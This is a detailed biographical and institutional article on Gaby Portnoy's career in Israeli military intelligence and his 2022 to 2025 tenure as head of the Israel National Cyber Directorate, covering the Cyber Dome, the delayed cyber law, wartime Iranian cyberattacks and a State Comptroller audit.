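# Gaby Portnoy: his career in Israeli military intelligence and at the National Cyber Directorate

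## Military intelligence and private industry, 1988 to 2022

Gaby Portnoy is a retired Israeli brigadier general who headed the Israel National Cyber Directorate (INCD), the agency responsible for civilian cyber defence, from February 2022 to February 2025. In June 2022 he announced the Cyber Dome, a national defence programme built on big data and AI (Tel Aviv University, *Press Kit*, 2022). He also led the agency through the first sixteen months of the war that began in October 2023. Before that he spent 31 years in military intelligence and about two years at a small medical device company. Those earlier years are much harder to trace, because most of the public information about them comes from short conference biographies and a handful of news reports from the week of his appointment. These sources conflict on some basic points.

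### The Military Intelligence Directorate

Portnoy's known military career took place in Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate, which Israelis usually call Aman, from its Hebrew initials. According to the Israel Defense Forces' overview *Military Intelligence Directorate* (2021), the directorate's main task is to warn the government and the army of threats, both daily and in wartime. Its soldiers collect information from many kinds of source, process it and keep an up-to-date assessment of the situation. A research department uses this work to advise commanders and the prime minister, including on how likely a war is.

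Three main units collect intelligence for the directorate. Unit 8200 is the largest, with at least 5,000 soldiers on active duty. It gathers signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and carries out cyber operations. Unit 9900 works with maps and with satellite and aerial images. Unit 504 handles human sources. The directorate also has a commando unit, Sayeret Matkal, which takes its orders from the chief of the general staff.

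Portnoy's biographies place his service in the Intelligence Corps, whose chief, a brigadier general, answers to the head of Aman. The corps dates from the reforms that followed the intelligence failures of the 1973 war. English-language sources do not always distinguish it from Aman, and Unit 9900 is listed under both.

Portnoy retired as a brigadier general, the lowest of the Israeli army's three general ranks and one below the major general who heads the Military Intelligence Directorate. The headline *Israel approves former top general as cyber security chief*, on a story in The Independent (Uganda) from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, therefore somewhat overstates his rank. Brigadier general is still a senior rank within military intelligence. The commander of Unit 8200 holds it, according to Grey Dynamics' *Unit 8200*, and when the unit got a new deputy commander in 2021, the army promoted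 her to colonel for the job, as Shoval (2021) reported in *IDF's top intelligence unit gets its first female deputy commander*.

### From recruit to head of operations

The fullest account of Portnoy's service is Cybertech's *Gaby Portnoy*, a speaker profile for a conference in Tel Aviv. Billington CyberSecurity Summit's *Gaby Portnoy* matches it almost word for word, so the two count as one source, most likely a text that the INCD supplied. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce published a shorter biography with different wording.

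The Intelligence Corps recruited Portnoy in 1988, when he was about 18, into what Cybertech calls its Special Operations Directorate. This is probably a loose translation of the name of Aman's Special Operations Division, which includes Unit 81, a secret technology unit that builds equipment for combat soldiers and spies. It is unknown whether Portnoy had any connection to Unit 81. The biographies omit the rest of his early career and next mention three senior posts, without giving dates for any of them.

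Portnoy's posts included commander of Unit 9900. In *Investment in Civil Development Helps Push the Military Forward, Says Israeli Colonel*, Kabir (2019) interviewed one of Portnoy's successors, an outgoing commander identified only as Colonel Y. The unit collects and analyses all of the military's visual and geographical intelligence. It plans, builds and operates Israel's surveillance satellites, makes maps for the army and the security agencies, and studies images from satellites, aircraft and drones. It also flies some drones and writes the intelligence-gathering plans for air force pilots.

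Colonel Y's example was the 2007 Israeli attack on a Syrian nuclear reactor. The unit helped to locate and analyse the reactor, then prepared the precise geographic data that pilots needed in training for their bombs to hit the right place. Colonel Y said that much of the commander's work was with private industry. Companies were launching small, cheap satellites and investing heavily in self-driving cars, whose sensors and image-recognition software were also useful to the army. A commander could shape that market by placing a large order or asking for a change to an existing product. The unit developed some of the AI systems it used to analyse satellite images and bought others.

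The Jerusalem Post, an Israeli newspaper, visited the mapping agency inside Unit 9900 and described its tools. Soldiers can open a three-dimensional map on a tablet and go through a building room by room before they enter it. Analysts use AI to identify buildings in images, along with their height and window positions, so that pilots can choose a munition and an aiming point. During the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, they had to remap the area after every strike. Portnoy had left the army about two years earlier, so some of these tools may be newer than his command.

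Colonel Y's interview helps to date Portnoy's command roughly. Colonel Y was leaving in December 2019 after three years in the post, so he took over around the end of 2016. Portnoy left the army in 2019, so he must have held the command before Colonel Y. Portnoy may not have been a general at the time. Colonel Y held the post as a colonel, and only a later source, Israel Ministry of Defense's *IMOD Director General Visit to IDF's Unit 9900* (2026), gives the commander's rank as brigadier general. The date of Portnoy's final promotion is not on record.

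His other two senior posts look like staff jobs, although Cybertech lists all three as "command positions". One was head of the Planning, Standards and Budgets Department of the Intelligence Corps, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce shortens to head of planning. None of the biographies describes the department's work. Going by the title, its head would work out what the corps needs in the coming years and divide the money among its units, including money for Unit 9900's satellites, which are expensive.

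The other was head of operations for the Intelligence Corps, the one post that Kahana and Saban (2022) singled out in *Gaby Portnoy to head national cyber agency*, when they reported his appointment. Here too, his duties can only be inferred from the title. An operations chief in a military headquarters normally coordinates current activity, including which unit does what, in what order and with whose approval. That would fit the biographies' general statement that his posts combined intelligence, operations, strategy and international cooperation.

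The order in which he held the three posts is unclear. The biographies list head of operations first, Unit 9900 second and planning third. If they run from latest to earliest, as many CVs do, head of operations was his last military post. But they may equally well run from most to least important. According to all the fuller biographies, he retired in 2019 as a brigadier general, after 31 years.

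The biographies mention no operation in which Portnoy took part and no rank before his last, and they do not cover the years between his enlistment and his senior posts. Official secrecy accounts for some of these omissions. The Israeli army usually withholds the names of serving intelligence commanders, which is why Shoval had to write about a "Lt. Col. G." and why the commander of Unit 9900 in 2026 appears as "Brig. Gen. S." Press reports from Portnoy's own time in command may also give only an initial, and matching one to him would be guesswork.

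### Unit 8200 and the question of a cyber background

The Jerusalem Post reported in February 2022, just before the cabinet approved Portnoy's appointment as head of the National Cyber Directorate, that he had served in military intelligence Units 8200 and 9900. It did not say when he was in Unit 8200 or what he did there.

The claim appears in three texts, which seem to share a single origin. The Jerusalem Post repeated it in much the same words three years after its first article, in a report on Portnoy's successor. Ono Academic College's *PM Bennett Appoints Ono Grad Head of the Israel National Cyber Directorate* also includes it, but summarises the newspaper's first article and links to it.

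None of the official biographies mentions Unit 8200 or any other cyber unit. Their lists of posts begin with "among" or "including", so they are openly incomplete, and a short or junior posting could easily have been left out. Secrecy is a weaker explanation, because the army publicises appointments at Unit 8200, if only by initial, and the same biographies identify Unit 9900 by number. If Portnoy had held a significant post in Unit 8200, it is also hard to see why the INCD would leave Israel's most famous cyber unit out of its own director's biography. The newspaper may have had good sources, but it also called Portnoy the chief executive of his company, which was probably wrong, so his service in Unit 8200 remains possible but unconfirmed.

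The Jerusalem Post did not present Portnoy as a cyber specialist. Its reporter considered his background in the field "more than sufficient" and his management experience excellent, but thought he had less cyber experience than his predecessors, Yigal Unna and Buky Carmeli. When the government chose Unna, Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *PM Netanyahu to appoint new head of the national cybersecurity agency* (2017) introduced him by his existing job at the Israel National Cyber Bureau, whereas Portnoy's biographies list work in imagery, budgets and operations. As head of operations he very likely dealt with Unit 8200's work, since the unit belongs to the Intelligence Corps, but this is an inference from the organisation chart. The sources support describing him as a senior intelligence officer and manager, but not as a "cyber officer".

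### Two degrees and a medical device company

Portnoy has a bachelor's degree in industrial engineering from Shenkar College (the official biographies call the subject "Industrial Engineering and Design") and an MBA from Ono Academic College, which claims him as a graduate. The sources agree on both degrees, but only Zonebourse, a French-language investor database, dates them, giving 2004 for the first and 2016 for the second. If those dates are right, he took both degrees while he was in the army, in his mid-thirties and mid-forties. Neither is in computing, but industrial engineering, which is largely about running complicated organisations efficiently, suits someone who later headed a planning and budgets department.

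After the army he joined ENvizion Medical, which makes feeding tubes and a system for guiding them into place. Nurses and doctors pass these tubes through the nose to feed patients who cannot eat, and a misplaced tube can do serious harm. ENvizion's system tracks the tube by electromagnetic navigation as it goes in and has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, according to Startupim's company profile, *Envizion Medical*. Doron Besser founded the firm in September 2017. Startupim lists 11 to 50 employees and $24.2 million raised in two rounds.

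Zonebourse lists Portnoy's start date as 1 January 2020, though the day and month may be placeholders. While he was there, the company raised $18 million in September 2020, and by February 2021 it was aiming for a listing on the Tel Aviv stock exchange at a valuation of more than $60 million, according to news items that Startupim collected. His role in the fundraising and the listing plan is undocumented.

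The sources also differ on his title. The Jerusalem Post called him chief executive, and Ono Academic College copied the claim. But Startupim lists Besser, the founder, as chief executive and president, and no source independent of the newspaper calls Portnoy chief executive. The claim can be set aside unless better evidence turns up.

Chief operating officer is the best-supported version of Portnoy's title. Kahana and Saban, writing with Reuters, used it in February 2022, while he still held the job, as did a Xinhua report carried by The Independent (Uganda). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and Zonebourse also use it. These four sources are not all independent, because both news reports drew on statements from the prime minister's office. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also misspells the company's name as "EnVizon", as Kahana and Saban did, which suggests that some of the wording came from a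 common official text. Still, an official text from the week of Portnoy's appointment is a good source for the job he was about to leave.

Portnoy's title in the Cybertech and Billington CyberSecurity Summit biographies is deputy chief executive. This may be the operations chief's job in a different translation, since the usual Hebrew title for that job, *samankal tif'ul*, literally means "deputy general manager for operations" and could be translated either way. He could also have held both positions, or moved from one to the other. In any case, he was in the second tier of management at a company with a few dozen employees at most, and he was still there when Prime Minister Naftali Bennett picked him to run the INCD.

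## Appointment to the National Cyber Directorate in 2022

The agency that Bennett wanted Portnoy to run had existed in its current form for four years. Israeli governments had taken about fifteen years to decide who should protect the country's civilian computers, as most of the job moved from the Shin Bet, the internal security service, to civilian officials under the prime minister.

### From the Shin Bet to a civilian agency

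In December 2002 a committee of ministers made the Shin Bet responsible for protecting the country's most important computer systems. The service set up a unit to do this, the National Information Security Authority, known by its Hebrew initials as Re'em. Re'em could inspect organisations that the state classed as critical, give them instructions and penalise those that ignored the instructions, as Shimazu (2022) explains in *The Cyber Defense Organizations Protecting Israel's Critical Infrastructure and Related Challenges*. It did not protect small businesses, charities or the general public.

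Benjamin Netanyahu, then prime minister, reopened the question in 2010. According to Yigal Unna's *ישראל כמובילת סייבר עולמית* ("Israel as a Global Cyber Leader", 2026), he did so because he had seen how Unit 8200's offensive cyber work was developing and had read a novel about a world war between the United States and China that combined cyberattacks with conventional weapons. Netanyahu asked Isaac Ben-Israel, a professor and retired major general, for a national plan. In August 2011 the government accepted Ben-Israel's recommendations and created the National Cyber Bureau, which Eviatar Matania opened in January 2012. The Bureau advised the prime minister, wrote national strategy and encouraged research and industry, but did not defend any networks itself.

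The Shin Bet remained responsible for critical infrastructure while officials argued over the division of powers. The government had given the Bureau 120 days from its founding to propose an overall approach to cyber defence. Settling who was responsible for what took about three years, according to *היבטים בהיערכות המדינה להגנת המרחב הקיברנטי* ("Aspects of the State's Preparedness to Protect Cyberspace"), a 2016 audit by the State Comptroller, Israel's independent auditor.

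The government settled the matter in February 2015 by passing two resolutions that created a second body, the National Cyber Security Authority. According to Solomon's *Prime minister appoints new cybersecurity chief*, the Bureau would keep strategy, policy and technology, and the Authority would run day-to-day defence. The delays continued. The Bureau missed an August 2015 deadline for showing the prime minister how the Shin Bet would hand over its duties, and the Authority did not get its first head, Buky Carmeli, for almost a year.

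Carmeli's Authority started work in April 2016 and soon absorbed most of Re'em's duties. It took over supervision of bodies including the electricity company, the railways, Ben Gurion Airport, the national water company and the Bank of Israel. The Shin Bet continued to supervise the telecommunications companies, including the main landline, mobile and cable operators and the owner of an undersea cable. The INCD therefore took over the Shin Bet's civilian cyber powers in most sectors but not in telecommunications, an exception that some accounts leave out.

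The Bureau and the Authority worked side by side for less than two years. Unna blames overlapping responsibilities, which also involved the Shin Bet and Malmab, the defence ministry's security department. He says the overlap made orderly work impossible. He had an interest in seeing it that way because he went on to lead the merged agency, but the State Comptroller had already complained that the 2015 resolution did not make clear enough who had authority over what. On 17 December 2017 the government merged the two bodies into the Israel National Cyber Directorate. Matania and Carmeli both left, and Netanyahu chose Unna to run the new agency.

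The choice was somewhat ironic because Unna had spent most of his career in the Shin Bet. The Jerusalem Post's *Netanyahu names new cyber chief* mentioned reports of past struggles between the service and the new civilian bodies, and concluded that the Shin Bet or its alumni now effectively controlled all of the state's cyber defence. That was fair for civilian cyber defence but too sweeping overall, since the army has its own cyber defence brigade and Malmab looks after the defence industries.

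### What the director general controls

The director general reports directly to the prime minister. In 2020 the directorate had 350 employees, according to *Yigal Unna* (2020), a profile on the Israeli technology news site CTech. Their work ranges from policy and technology to handling live attacks. The directorate also runs the national Cyber Emergency Response Team, which takes reports of attacks around the clock and helps the victims.

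The director general's power over other organisations varies widely. It is greatest over the critical infrastructure that a 1998 law on security in public bodies lists by name. Yet when the Shin Bet oversaw these organisations, the State Comptroller found several of them behind schedule in carrying out the agency's security requirements, and advised the government to look for better ways to enforce them.

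In most of the rest of the economy, the ministry in charge of each sector, such as health or energy, handles regulation, and the directorate gives the ministries professional guidance. Israel still had no general cyber law when Portnoy was appointed, and the directorate operated mainly under government resolutions. Shimazu notes that it lacked the investigative powers of the police. Its head therefore had to rely largely on advice and persuasion outside critical infrastructure.

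The directorate also has to persuade the intelligence services. It belongs to a joint mechanism nicknamed "the Organ", along with Unit 8200, the army's cyber defence brigade, the Shin Bet, the foreign intelligence service Mossad and Malmab. Unna describes conflicts inside it. Intelligence agencies want to protect their sources, while defenders want to use the information, often openly, to warn potential victims. Investigators like to watch an attacker until they have the whole picture, but defenders want to stop the attack as soon as they see it. A director general who has worked in intelligence will at least know the other agencies' reasons. This is one argument for choosing someone like Portnoy, though there is no record of Bennett making it.

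### Yigal Unna's four years

Unna joined Unit 8200 in about 1988 and left as a captain in 1995, when the Shin Bet recruited him. His posts there included head of the cyber warfare unit and, from 2014 to 2017, head of the signals intelligence and cyber division, which was also responsible for Re'em. Cybertech's *Yigal Unna* equates this last post with the rank of major general, one rank above Portnoy's. Until 2017 the public knew him only as "Y". In June of that year he moved to the National Cyber Bureau to set up its technology unit. Six months later, when he was 46, Netanyahu chose him to lead the merged directorate.

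Unna took over in January 2018. The Jerusalem Post counted him as Israel's third cyber chief, after Matania and Carmeli, but the first to hold the directorate's full powers, including those that had come from the Shin Bet. The best-known attack of his tenure hit Israeli water systems in the spring of 2020. Others attributed it to Iran, but Unna never named the attacker. He said people would remember that May as a turning point in cyber warfare. He told the newspaper Calcalist that nobody could prevent attacks altogether, so his job was to make sure they did not succeed. He compared this to accepting new Covid-19 infections while trying to avoid any deaths.

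In February 2022, The Jerusalem Post credited Unna and Carmeli with keeping Israel relatively free of the very large hacks seen in the United States and elsewhere. But it added that successful major attacks had become more frequent during the pandemic, as much of the economy moved online, and that Iran's abilities had improved significantly. Unna was more upbeat in his farewell statement, saying that the directorate had fully achieved its basic mission of defending critical infrastructure and had blocked thousands of attacks before they could do broad damage.

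### Seven weeks without a permanent head

The directorate and the prime minister's office announced Unna's departure on 5 January 2022. The Jerusalem Post reported that he had decided to step down, without giving a reason, and that there had been no outward sign that he was about to leave. Netanyahu's national security adviser had left about a month after Bennett replaced Netanyahu as prime minister in 2021, but Unna had stayed on for another half-year. The post traditionally has no fixed term, and earlier cyber chiefs had served for varying periods.

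Bennett had no successor ready, so Unna's deputy, whom the newspaper did not name, ran the agency in the meantime. The previous handover was faster. In December 2017, CTech's *Head of Israel's National Cyber Bureau to Step Down* reported that Matania would leave at the end of the year. The government approved the merger a week later, and Netanyahu named Unna before the end of the month, according to *Netanyahu Names Israel's New National Cybersecurity Chief* (Kahan, 2017). Netanyahu, however, had a candidate already working in the organisation, while Bennett recruited Portnoy from a medical device company.

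The government laid down a procedure for appointing the head of the directorate in its 2017 merger resolution, although The Jerusalem Post called the replacement process "amorphous" because no cyber law governed it. The notes to the Government of Israel's *הצעת חוק הגנת הסייבר הלאומית, התשפ"ו-2026* (2026), a national cyber defence bill, describe this procedure. The job is exempt from public tender, so the state does not have to advertise it or hold a competition. The prime minister makes the appointment with the government's approval, after an appointments committee gives its opinion on the candidate's qualifications and suitability. The head must also have expertise, background and experience in fields connected with Israel's cyber affairs.

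That last requirement is loosely worded. Stricter wording might have been a problem for a candidate with Portnoy's background, but "fields connected with" cyber affairs could easily include running operations for the Intelligence Corps. The committee would have had to judge this, and its opinion on Portnoy is not on record.

It is also unclear when Bennett decided to appoint Portnoy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce biography dates the decision to January 2022, within weeks of Unna's exit, but the press reported it only in the days before the cabinet vote in February. Both could be right if the committee's review took up the time between. The biography may also have mistakenly given the month the job fell vacant. A later Cybertech profile dates the appointment to February.

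The cabinet approved Portnoy on Sunday 20 February 2022, nearly seven weeks after Unna's departure. The Independent (Uganda), which reported the vote from a statement by the prime minister's office, described him as "handpicked" by Bennett. The result was never in much doubt, since cabinets could generally be relied on to approve a prime minister's own candidate for such a post, as The Jerusalem Post had observed when Netanyahu nominated Unna. Portnoy had never worked at the directorate. Eyal Caspi, whom ministers approved as fire commissioner at the same meeting, had spent 35 years in the fire service and was the first commissioner to rise through its ranks, Kahana and Saban reported.

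### Portnoy and his predecessors

Portnoy and Unna, who was about two years younger, both entered military intelligence in about 1988. Unna then spent nearly three decades in signals intelligence and cyber operations, while Portnoy's known senior posts were in imagery, planning and operations. Carmeli was also a specialist, with more than twenty years in Unit 8200 and the defence establishment. His last job before the Authority was running the technological unit at Malmab, which led cyber defence for the defence ministry and the arms industry.

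Portnoy had less cyber experience than these two. The Jerusalem Post did not see this as an obstacle and wrote that he was "viewed as a top-notch candidate", but did not say by whom. The reporter was writing before the cabinet vote and had likely heard from people close to the decision, so the praise may partly be the government's own case for its candidate.

The newspaper left Matania out of the comparison, though Portnoy resembles him more than any other predecessor. Matania studied physics and mathematics, earned a doctorate in judgement and decision-making, and worked in military research, venture capital and the defence ministry's training programmes for gifted recruits. He had not made his career in cyber operations either, and he built the Bureau from nothing. The Bureau, however, was a policy office. From 2018 the director general also had to direct the response to live attacks, which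 had been Carmeli's job, and a specialist's experience would have been more useful for that work.

Official statements about the two appointments differed in the same way. In 2017 Netanyahu praised Unna's "considerable experience in all cyber fields", in the translation by the Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In their report on the vote, Kahana and Saban quote no endorsement from Bennett and only briefly summarize Portnoy's military career and his job at the time. Bennett's reasons for preferring a general manager from outside the field remain unknown.

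No contemporary criticism of the appointment is known. The Jerusalem Post reported "wide support and no known detractors", but this is limited evidence, because Portnoy's name had been public for only a few days and few people outside military intelligence could have known his work. No rival candidates are known either. There was no tender and so no public list of applicants, and Bennett may have considered several people or only one.

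The closest thing to an objection to Portnoy's appointment is an earlier criticism of the hiring method. In 2016 the State Comptroller criticised the government for exempting professional posts at the National Cyber Security Authority from public tender. Officials had argued that the posts had to be filled urgently and that the work was secret. The Comptroller replied that the Authority was a civilian body that had given itself a long time to hire most of its staff, and that open competition would be fairer and attract more suitable candidates. A year later the government extended the exemption to the head of the merged directorate, and Bennett was able to use it in 2022.

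## Three years in office: the Cyber Dome, the cyber law and the war

Portnoy gave his first public speech as director general on 28 June 2022, about four months into the job. He spoke at Cyber Week, a yearly conference that the INCD runs with Tel Aviv University, and announced the Cyber Dome. Early in his term he also promised to get Israel's long-delayed cyber law passed. He was still working on both when the war began in October 2023.

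### The Cyber Dome

The name Cyber Dome comes from Iron Dome, the system that shoots down rockets fired at Israel. According to Tel Aviv University's press kit, Portnoy said the programme would "synchronize nation-level real-time detection, analysis and mitigation of threats". The INCD would also offer organisations tools and services to protect themselves, and methods previously reserved for critical infrastructure would spread to more of government and business. Israel National News quoted him as saying the directorate would start looking at whole sectors of the economy instead of individual organisations.

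In the announcement, Portnoy spoke of big data and AI, but reports of the speech do not specify which data the INCD would collect or what the AI would do with it. The idea was presumably to pool signs of attack from many networks and use software to find patterns that no single organisation could see.

He gave more detail in an interview with The Jerusalem Post in the spring of 2025, just after he left office. He said the INCD could see certain technical logs, which he likened to metadata and to seeing a traffic jam without seeing who was in each car. Logs of this kind typically record which machines connected to each other and when, which can be enough to spot an intruder without reading anyone's messages. The system should find a threat inside an organisation's network and stop it automatically. Portnoy also said that it used a mix of tools, just as Israel's air defences combine Iron Dome,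 David's Sling and Arrow, which have different roles.

The layers were organisational as well as technical. IsraelDefense's *Israel's Cyber Chief* reports that at Cyber Week in 2024, Portnoy described a national Cyber Dome working alongside cloud-based monitoring centres for sectors and individual organisations. He gave the example of CyberShield, a monitoring-centre project the INCD was still developing.

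It is hard to judge how well any of this worked. The figure of 1,500 attacks stopped, given with Portnoy's 2022 speech, covered the year before he announced the programme. In January 2023 he said that Israel had repelled more than 1,000 attempted attacks, and the news agency JNS credited this to the country's cyber defence authorities in general. Five months later he said that the Cyber Dome was expanding and thanked Google and Microsoft for their help with it. The reports of his speeches do not give the number of organisations connected to it, the number of attacks it caught or its rate of false alarms.

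The only outside evidence is a one-line entry in a State Comptroller audit, and it is not encouraging. The Comptroller published the audit, *היערכות המדינה לאירועי סייבר ותפקודה במהלך מלחמת חרבות ברזל* ("The State's Preparedness for Cyber Incidents and Its Functioning during the Swords of Iron War"), in June 2026, and it covers most of Portnoy's term. The entry lists gaps in the INCD's national infrastructure for detecting cyber incidents before the war, some of which have since been fixed. It does not mention the Cyber Dome, but Portnoy had said the programme would provide detection at national level.

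Apart from the Cyber Dome, Portnoy said little about AI in public. In the 2025 interview he said that it helps both attackers and defenders improve. Dadi Gertler, an INCD executive director, had said much the same at Cyber Week in 2023. Portnoy sounded more worried in an assessment from October 2024, in which he listed the AI revolution among the reasons hostile groups were improving faster than usual. A heading in Tel Aviv University's 2023 press kit credits "Israel's cyber chief" with using generative AI to thwart threats, but this seems to be a mix-up with Ronen Bar, then head of the Shin Bet, who talked about his own service's AI platform that day.

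### The cyber law

Shortly after taking office, Portnoy told The Jerusalem Post that he would get the cyber law passed after his predecessors had failed, but it still had not passed when he left office.

The law mattered because the INCD had little power outside critical infrastructure. Several hundred other organisations counted as essential, but ministries had full authority over some, partial authority over others and none over the rest. Hundreds of thousands of ordinary businesses received only recommendations. Shwartz Altshuler points out in a Times of Israel blog post that large parts of the economy therefore had no binding standard of cyber protection.

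The State Comptroller traces the attempts to change this. When Portnoy arrived, a team of officials from several ministries was already supposed to be working on new rules. It met four times between May and July 2022, then stopped work when its chairman, the director general of the Prime Minister's Office, resigned. The INCD blamed the early election. It carried on alone and began to draft a bill.

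In March 2023 Portnoy wrote to Gila Gamliel, then intelligence minister, that the economy's cyber protection was inadequate, mainly because organisations had not taken the risk seriously. He said the country needed legislation. In June, Netanyahu, prime minister again, called a special meeting of ministers on cyber threats and AI. Portnoy showed them the state of protection in each sector, a rise in attempted attacks to 2.5 times the earlier level, and the main points of his bill. His interview dates this presentation to early 2023.

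Portnoy argued that other countries had legislated first. An INCD comparison from the same month dates Germany's national law to 2015, Britain's and Australia's to 2018, and that of the United States to 2022. The European Union had adopted rules in 2016 and widened them in 2022. According to Portnoy, these laws generally require important organisations to protect themselves adequately and to report serious attacks, often within 24 to 72 hours. Netanyahu asked a small team, including Portnoy, for a first recommendation within six weeks. The INCD planned to publish a draft in December 2023.

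The war upset that plan but led to a narrower law. Companies that host data or run digital services for others are valuable targets because attackers who break into one can reach many of its customers. Before the war, nobody in government could give these companies binding orders on cyber security, and the INCD complained that some did not cooperate even during an attack. Emergency regulations took effect on 8 November 2023, and a temporary law followed on 6 December. It allows the INCD, the Shin Bet and Malmab to give these companies instructions during what it defines as a severe attack. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed the law to last seven months and extended it twice, the second time until 17 November 2025.

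Portnoy described the temporary powers as modest. He said they let the INCD enter a private company's network only in a grave situation, which it had to prove to the Attorney General's Office, which has a team of cyber advisers. The Comptroller describes a weaker safeguard than proof in advance, a duty to report to the Attorney General and a Knesset committee on the cases in which the INCD gave orders. The two accounts may describe different parts of the procedure. The INCD said that it had not needed its binding powers up to April 2024 because the law's existence had made companies more cooperative. By the end of August it had reported using them in a number of cases, but the published audit does not give the number.

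Portnoy had criticised the INCD's previous leadership for demanding too much access to companies' networks. His approach was to send companies large amounts of threat information, often in real time, well before he might need to enter their networks.

In January 2024, after a request from Portnoy, Netanyahu ordered the INCD to submit a draft of the permanent cyber law within three months and told ministers to cooperate. The INCD circulated a draft in March and a revised one in November. By June 2025 the ministries had still not settled their disagreements, and there was no timetable for submitting the bill.

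Portnoy's explanation was that he had chosen the harder task of writing a law for the whole country, not only for the INCD. This meant defining each ministry's powers and reaching agreement with all the security agencies, each of which had its own ideas. His explanation is believable, and the INCD told the Comptroller that it had to find common ground among 14 regulators and that money was another obstacle. But the broad scope was the INCD's own decision, and the National Security Council, which was supposed to help settle disputes, said the INCD had not asked for help until November 2024. Portnoy also credited Netanyahu with pushing the law forward, but the council said there had been no discussions with the prime minister about it since June 2023.

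In the spring of 2025, Portnoy thought the law could be months away. His successor, Yossi Karadi, published a new draft in January 2026, which law.co.il's *Israel Publishes Draft Bill on National Cyber Protection* (2026) describes as the government's third attempt in recent years. The bill would require essential organisations to meet basic standards of protection and report attacks, with fines for non-compliance and criminal liability in some cases, according to Barnea Jaffa Lande's *Israel Publishes National Cybersecurity Draft Bill*. The Jerusalem Post reported that Karadi had hoped it would pass in March, before election season. The Knesset approved the first of three readings on 8 June 2026, according to the law firm Gornitzky's *National Cyber Defense Bill* (2026). It is unclear whether the Knesset has voted on the bill since.

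### Iran and the war

Portnoy treated Iran as the main threat from the beginning. In his 2022 speech he called it Israel's "dominant rival in cyber, together with Hezbollah and Hamas", according to JNS's *Israel National Cyber Directorate Announces National 'Cyber-Dome'* (2022). Nine days earlier, an Iranian cyberattack had set off false rocket sirens in Jerusalem and Eilat. The authorities played it down at the time. Portnoy later told The Jerusalem Post that the hackers had broken into municipal loudspeakers that announce the start of the Sabbath, not the army's warning system. Some of the loudspeakers had no password.

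A year later he warned that anyone who attacked Israeli citizens online would face consequences. He named individual Iranian and Hezbollah operatives and spoke about MuddyWater, an Iranian hacking group that had attacked the Technion, Israel's leading technical university. Kahan, in *No paruski*, noted that Portnoy did not mention Russia, although hackers linked to the Kremlin had also targeted Israeli networks. The INCD replied, without naming any attackers, that it was ready for all of them. Kahan attributed the omission to the government's policy of maintaining relations with Moscow.

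Portnoy has said that he reached his office at 9:30 a.m. on 7 October 2023 and by noon had warned the whole economy to go on a cyber war footing. The INCD switched to emergency work and called up reservists. A month later he told CNN's Lyngaas that he was "very concerned" about more serious Iranian attacks on infrastructure (*Israel's cyber defense chief tells CNN he's concerned Iran could increase severity*). At that point, suspected Iranian hackers were mostly claiming to have broken into security cameras, with little practical effect. Portnoy said hackers tied to Hezbollah were also using private cameras to try to follow Israeli soldiers.

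Portnoy repeatedly said that attacks had tripled, but he did not always mean the same thing. *Israel Cyber Chief on the Cyber Dimension of the Swords of Iron* (Kogosowski, 2024) reports that in April 2024 he was referring to attacks linked to Iran. At Cyber Week that year he applied the figure to attacks in general, and in 2025 to "cyber threats". None of the reports explains what the INCD counted. The figure is best taken as a rough official estimate of a real increase. The State Comptroller also describes an increase but does not give a multiple.

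The most serious known attack on a hospital in this period hit Ziv Medical Center in Safed, in northern Israel. At Cyber Week, Portnoy called the attack "thwarted", but in 2025 he called it the one successful hack of an Israeli hospital during the war. Both descriptions could be true, because the main damage was the theft of private information rather than the disruption of medical equipment. The interview dates the attack to December 2023, and Kogosowski's report dates it to January 2024. Portnoy blamed Black Shadow, a group that he said worked for Iran's intelligence ministry, and on stage he showed the names and photographs of six of its members. He said Iran did not attack hospitals before the war but now attacked all of them.

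The INCD's largest known recovery operation followed a faulty software update from the American security company CrowdStrike, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world on 19 July 2024. In Israel it temporarily shut down 14 hospitals and four major banks. Portnoy held a secure video call with his senior staff, then called people back to the office or sent them straight to the organisations in trouble. Dozens of responders went out, and by Sunday, when the Israeli working week begins, the major institutions were running again. Because the crash was an accident, it tested how quickly the INCD could organise repairs, not whether it could keep attackers out. Portnoy used it as an example of what hackers might one day do on purpose.

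By 2025 Portnoy thought Iran had become more dangerous in some ways. It had doubled its investment in cyber weapons in 18 months, he said, and its intelligence ministry and Revolutionary Guards, once rivals, now worked together. Hezbollah had become part of the same operation. But he did not consider Iran a true cyber power. Russia had given Iran some training but, as far as he had seen, none of its best tools.

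### The State Comptroller's audit

In the same interview, Portnoy said that during the war the INCD had stopped "the vast majority of attacks" and had kept all of them from affecting the country's ability to function, but that many gaps remained. In June 2026, the State Comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, described those gaps and called them a "comprehensive and significant warning", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel audit flags cyber gaps, urges national action to strengthen security*.

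Englman's office started the audit in February 2023, before the war, and later widened it to cover wartime performance. It finished most of the work in August 2024 and made further checks from November 2024 to June 2025. A Knesset subcommittee released only parts of the report for security reasons, which is probably why so many findings refer to "some" organisations without giving a number.

The audit supports Portnoy on the central point. It reports that no cyber incident significantly harmed Israel's economy from the start of the war to June 2025. However, the State Comptroller bases this on statements by the INCD and the Shin Bet, so it is not independent confirmation. The audit also counts hundreds of incidents between 7 October 2023 and 30 April 2024 that could have caused significant damage. The INCD's records on these lacked information needed to investigate and learn from them, so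 it is hard to judge how close any of them came to causing such damage.

Portnoy himself had reported in October 2024 that the economy's cyber defences were not good enough. He cited a Hebrew proverb meaning that strength does not last forever, and warned that attackers were improving dramatically. The INCD put the cost of cyberattacks at 12 billion shekels a year, and Portnoy thought closing the gaps could cut this by as much as half. His public claim and the audit are therefore closer than they first appear. The country had avoided a major failure, but both he and the Comptroller thought its defences were too weak to be relied on to prevent one in future.

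Several of the failings concern the INCD directly. From 2020 to June 2025 it did not send the prime minister and other senior figures the half-yearly reports it owed them on the protection of critical computer systems. The lapse began before Portnoy's appointment and continued throughout his term. The committee responsible for those systems, which he chaired, did not meet for the first 14 months of the war. The INCD and the National Emergency Authority held no national cyber exercise in the six years before the war. The next one, a tabletop exercise, took place in November 2024. The INCD did not measure protection consistently across economic sectors until the war was under way.

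On Portnoy's instructions, the INCD wrote a new national threat assessment, which he approved in September 2023, about a month before the war. But the department that guided the ministries did not use the assessment to guide them. In 2023, the certification scores of some critical infrastructure bodies indicated a limited ability to cope with attackers. The scores had improved by June 2025, though not enough. The INCD objected that a score does not fully reflect how well a body is protected in practice.

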